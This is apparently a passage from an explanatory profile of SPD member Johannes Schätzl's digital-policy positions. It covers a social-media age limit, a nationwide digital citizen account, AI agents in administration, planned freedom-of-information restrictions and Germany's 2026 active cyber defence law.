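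Others object that a ban cuts young people off from information. Some teenagers follow politics mainly on TikTok and similar platforms. The youth versions partly address this for those over 14. The June statement says children are citizens in their own right and entitled to take part in digital life, but it offers 13-year-olds who are interested in politics media education rather than an account.

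EU law is the hardest obstacle to a German age limit. The Digital Services Act already regulates how platforms protect minors, and in 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general duties on online platforms established in another member state. Most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a German age limit might apply to platforms based in Germany but not to the ones that most children use.

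In response to this, Schätzl and his co-signatories want a European rule first, with a national one as a fallback. That makes sense as a way to put pressure on Brussels, but it works only if a national law is feasible, and they did not explain how such a law would be compatible with the court's ruling. The SPD would also need the CDU/CSU's votes to pass one. Prien wants an age limit, but CSU leader Markus Söder has called a ban for under-16s "total nonsense". The signatories' deadline for a European solution is the end of December 2026.

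## Positions on digital government, public records and cyber defence

Germany's digital wallet, which could prove a teenager's age to a platform, is also part of a larger plan from Schätzl's working group. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's position paper *Ein bundesweites digitales Bürgerkonto* (14 July 2026) sets out the plan, which calls for a single online account for all federal, state and municipal public services. Schätzl presumably supports the plan because he leads the working group, but the paper has no named authors and the wording is not necessarily his.

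### One account for moving house

The paper opens with the example of someone who moves house. That person has to deal with several authorities, usually the residents' registration office for the new address and identity card, the vehicle registration authority for re-registering the car, and the municipality for a resident's parking permit and, if there is a dog, dog tax. Much of this can already be done online, but the procedures are rarely connected, so people enter the same details several times and still have to visit an office or post a letter for some of them.

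With the account, users would need only one login. An app or website would group address registration, the parking permit and the change to the vehicle records under the heading "I am moving", guide the user through them and prepare the applications. An overview page would show pending applications and deadlines, and official letters would arrive in a digital mailbox. Each authority would keep its responsibilities, so the municipality would still decide who gets a parking permit.

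Most of the change would be invisible to users. The working group wants to forbid authorities from asking for information that the administration already has, a principle known as "once only". After a move, the population register would therefore have to pass the new address to the vehicle registration authority and the parking permit office. The working group gives addresses and bank details as examples of such data, but does not list which authority could retrieve what from which register. The wallet would only confirm who is logging in and store documents such as a driving licence or a certificate of good conduct.

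Because states and municipalities run many of these services with their own software, the working group wants to amend Article 91c of the Basic Law, the German constitution. The amendment would let the federal government set uniform IT standards and build common infrastructure for all levels of government. The article already allows a federal law on online access to services if the Bundesrat consents, so the amendment would mainly affect the back-end systems.

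The constitutional change would be hard to pass because it needs two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. In the Bundestag, even the coalition and the Greens together are a few seats short, so they would need votes from the Left or the AfD. The working group does not discuss where the votes would come from, what the account would cost or when it would be complete.

The paper covers privacy only thinly. The working group promises secure identification and data exchange, but it also wants the state to respond to a move or a birth without being asked. That requires one authority to use information that people gave to another for a different purpose. The paper contains nothing on consent or on a record that would let users see who had looked up their data. Germany's 2021 law on linking public registers already provides for such a record, so including one would have been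 easy.

People who do not go online could still get their letters by post, although digital delivery would eventually become the standard. The working group does not promise that they could still apply on paper or at a counter. They would benefit from payments that need no application, such as child benefit in the form planned from 2027. The group also wants largely automatic tax assessments for simple cases, but these would arrive through the account.

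### Bureaucracy and AI agents

On 5 November 2025, Schätzl issued a statement on the cabinet's package to cut bureaucracy, which ranged from a digital "work-and-stay" agency to fully digital contracts for buying land. He used child benefit as an example and wanted a digital application that pays out in real time, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion. Eight months later, his working group welcomed a further step, payment without an application.

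In the same statement, he called digital sovereignty a central concern. He said a modern state must not become dependent on international technology companies, because the loss of control would create new obstacles to innovation. He did not say which products authorities should replace. The principle would obviously apply to the hosting and software of a nationwide account, but the July paper does not mention digital sovereignty.

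Schätzl has made no known statement on AI agents in public administration, meaning AI systems that carry out a task in several steps. The digital ministry has funded municipal pilot projects for them since March 2026, and in April state secretary Thomas Jarzombek told the Digital Committee that agents were the ministry's top issue in digitising the administration. *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* (Menhard, 2026) describes one such agent, Spark, which is supposed to check dozens of folders of documents for completeness and plausibility within hours.

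Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland told her that this treats a symptom. Authorities keep much of their knowledge in PDFs and other files made for human readers, and he wants them to store it as structured data instead. Conventional software could then handle many cases, with consistent results that can be traced back to the data. Menhard also criticises the agents for making too many mistakes. That objection will probably weaken as models improve, but it will still matter whether a citizen can find out why an authority refused an application.

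The July paper comes closest to a position from Schätzl's side. In it, the working group argues that a "Germany app" falls short if it only uses an AI bot to guide people through existing services. This argument criticises putting a chatbot in front of an unreformed administration, but leaves open whether officials should use agents for their own work. The working group's remedy, connected registers, is closer to Kaufmann's than to the ministry's.

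### The Freedom of Information Act

Since 2006, anyone has been able to request records from federal authorities under the Freedom of Information Act. On 2 July 2026, the leaders of the CDU, CSU and SPD agreed on far-reaching restrictions on this right (Reuter, 2026, *Schwarz-Rot plant Frontalangriff auf Journalismus und Transparenz*).

| | Current law | Coalition leaders' plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
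| Reason for the request | None needed | A "legitimate interest" |
| Who can ask | Anyone, including associations and companies | Individuals only, possibly only Germans and other EU citizens living in Germany |
| Fees | 500 euros at most | No cap, fees to cover costs |
| Officials' names | Usually visible | Always blacked out |
| Security | Exceptions for internal and external security | Authorities could also cite "complex threat situations" |

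The coalition agreement had promised a reform "with added value" for citizens. In *Punkt 32 der Koalitionsbeschlüsse hat es in sich*, Volmer (2026) wrote that the CDU/CSU had got its way after all. But the SPD's leaders had also agreed to the plan, apparently without consulting the members who work on the subject. One of them told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that they had been completely steamrolled.

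Schätzl is the SPD group's rapporteur for the subject and sits on the interior committee. He told the Tagesspiegel that the plan would restrict core elements of the law so severely that it amounted to de facto abolition, and that he would refuse to vote for it (Reuter, 2026, *Mehr als eine halbe Million Menschen wollen Informationsfreiheit retten*). One member cannot stop a bill, but it is awkward for a governing group if its own negotiator has publicly ruled out voting for the result.

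Within a week of the leaders' decision, the SPD's working groups for interior, digital and legal affairs took a similar position in a joint paper. They rejected any reduction in the existing rights of citizens, the press and civil society, and announced that the parliamentary group would not agree to abolish the current level of transparency. In their view, the law's exceptions had protected legitimate security interests without fail for twenty years. They supported making the law simpler and easier to understand. According to Reuter, they were also open to reviewing publication duties in special laws on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply.

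The SPD group's chair, Matthias Miersch, instead defended the reform and spoke of obvious abuse, especially from abroad, according to *SPD verteidigt Reform des Informationsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026). This concern is a serious one, because a foreign intelligence service could file many harmless-looking requests and combine the answers, and an authority that is not allowed to ask for reasons would find this hard to notice.

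However, according to FragDenStaat, an organisation that helps people file freedom of information requests, the government recently had to admit in court that it had no indication of sensitive information ever becoming public through them. It is also unclear whether the restrictions would save work, because officials would have to examine each applicant's interest and perhaps nationality. Germany's information commissioners called both security and less bureaucracy pretexts for the restrictions.

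FragDenStaat addressed its petition against the plan to the SPD group. WeAct's *SPD, stoppt den Frontalangriff auf die Informationsfreiheit!* passed 500,000 signatures in just over a week. In early November the organisation handed more than 680,000 signatures to SPD general secretary Tim Klüssendorf and several members of the Bundestag. The government was still working on the reform in September, according to *Regierung hält an Reform von Informationsfreiheitsgesetz fest* (2026).

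By then the Interior Ministry had found another way to restrict access to government information. Human Rights Watch's *Erneuter Angriff auf die Informationsfreiheit in Deutschland* (2026) reported that a draft law on transparency and the protection of critical infrastructure leaked on 5 November. According to FragDenStaat's analysis, summarised in Reuter's *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken* (2026), the draft would remove information on energy, transport, finance, health, water, food, information technology and telecommunications from the scope of the Freedom of Information Act. If read broadly, this exemption could cover much of the government's digital policy.

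In July, the SPD working groups offered to review rules on critical infrastructure, by which they meant publication duties in special laws. The draft goes much further. Reuter (2026) reports in *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“* that an official at the federal data protection commissioner's office called the draft too sweeping and legally questionable. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten*, written for the expert group AG KRITIS, Atug (2026) shares the aim of protecting infrastructure but disputes that less transparency increases security.

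In mid-November the text was still a ministry draft. Schätzl has made no known statement on it, and his refusal in July concerned the earlier plan. But supporting the draft would seem to require him to abandon his working group's demand that nobody lose existing rights.

### Active cyber defence

If hackers use a server abroad to attack a German hospital, the authorities can help the hospital block the traffic from within Germany. They could also break into the foreign server to stop the attack, or destroy the data on it so that the hackers cannot use the server again. Supporters call such measures "active cyber defence", while critics tend to call them "hackbacks". The two terms have no generally accepted dividing line.

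Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt wanted federal authorities to be able to intervene in this way. The SPD had already accepted the general idea in the coalition agreement of May 2025, which announced more active cyber defence within the limits of the constitution. Schätzl's reservations, which Table.Media first reported in October 2025, concerned the legal limits.

Schätzl set out his views on cyber defence more fully in an interview with the newspaper *Handelsblatt* about the ministry's draft. He welcomed stronger cyber defence but rejected hackbacks "as a form of digital counter-attack", according to osna.fm's *SPD Demands Legal Clarity Before Authorising German Cyber‑Defense Powers*. He also wanted the law to define the term precisely, because he thought nobody could enforce the limits on the authorities' powers otherwise.

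Schätzl's second objection was that authorities should not enter or manipulate a system unless they know beyond doubt that it belongs to the attacker's infrastructure. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so the server in the example might belong to a small company that knows nothing about the attack, and it might run something important. Schätzl warned that a premature response could hit innocent people or escalate a conflict. He added that international law and the Geneva Conventions also bind states in cyberspace.

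Such certainty is hard to reach, since an attack may be over before investigators have traced it. The government stresses the need for speed, and its bill, published by the Bundestag, is meant to let the federal police forces and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stop attacks to prevent or limit serious harm. Blocking an attack on one hospital also leaves the attacker free to try another. *Germany's new Cyber Active Defense Law*, a statement from the think tank interface, puts the damage from cyberattacks at 267 billion euros a year and points to Russian and Chinese attackers, but notes that the draft set a relatively low threshold for countermeasures.

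The cabinet adopted the bill in May 2026. It would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office to disrupt or destroy attackers' IT systems, according to heise online's *Permission for Hackback*. Dobrindt described it in terms close to what Schätzl had rejected: "We strike back; we neutralize the threat." In the Bundestag in June, Dobrindt spoke of a switch from reconnaissance to defence (Dobrindt 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*).

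Reactions within the SPD varied. Its interior policy spokesperson, Sebastian Fiedler, was reluctant to give so many agencies such extensive powers and preferred a few very well-equipped ones, according to osna.fm's *Cyber Power Shift Sparks Controversy*. Others in the party praised the bill when the cabinet adopted it. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens called it "technically extremely poor" and complained that it did not make clear who would be allowed to do what, according to osna.fm's *Greens Slam Cybersecurity Law as Poorly Crafted While SPD Praises Bill*.

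In its motion *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), the Left asked the Bundestag to reject hackbacks altogether. Luke Hoß, who had also run in Passau in 2025, was one of the signatories.

On 12 November the Bundestag passed the bill with the votes of CDU/CSU and the SPD, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The debate was scheduled for only half an hour. Bitkom (2026) accepted that the state needed to be able to do more, but warned the same day of deep intrusions into IT systems and considerable burdens on companies that have nothing to do with an attack. Schätzl has a similar worry about innocent parties.

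It is not known how Schätzl voted or whether he considers his conditions met. He could defend a yes vote by citing the bill's stated purpose, which is to stop attacks rather than to retaliate. But a power to destroy systems abroad goes well beyond blocking, and whether its use remains defensive will depend on how sure the police must be about whose system they are entering. The Bundesrat approved the law on 20 November (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026), leaving only the federal president's signature and publication.
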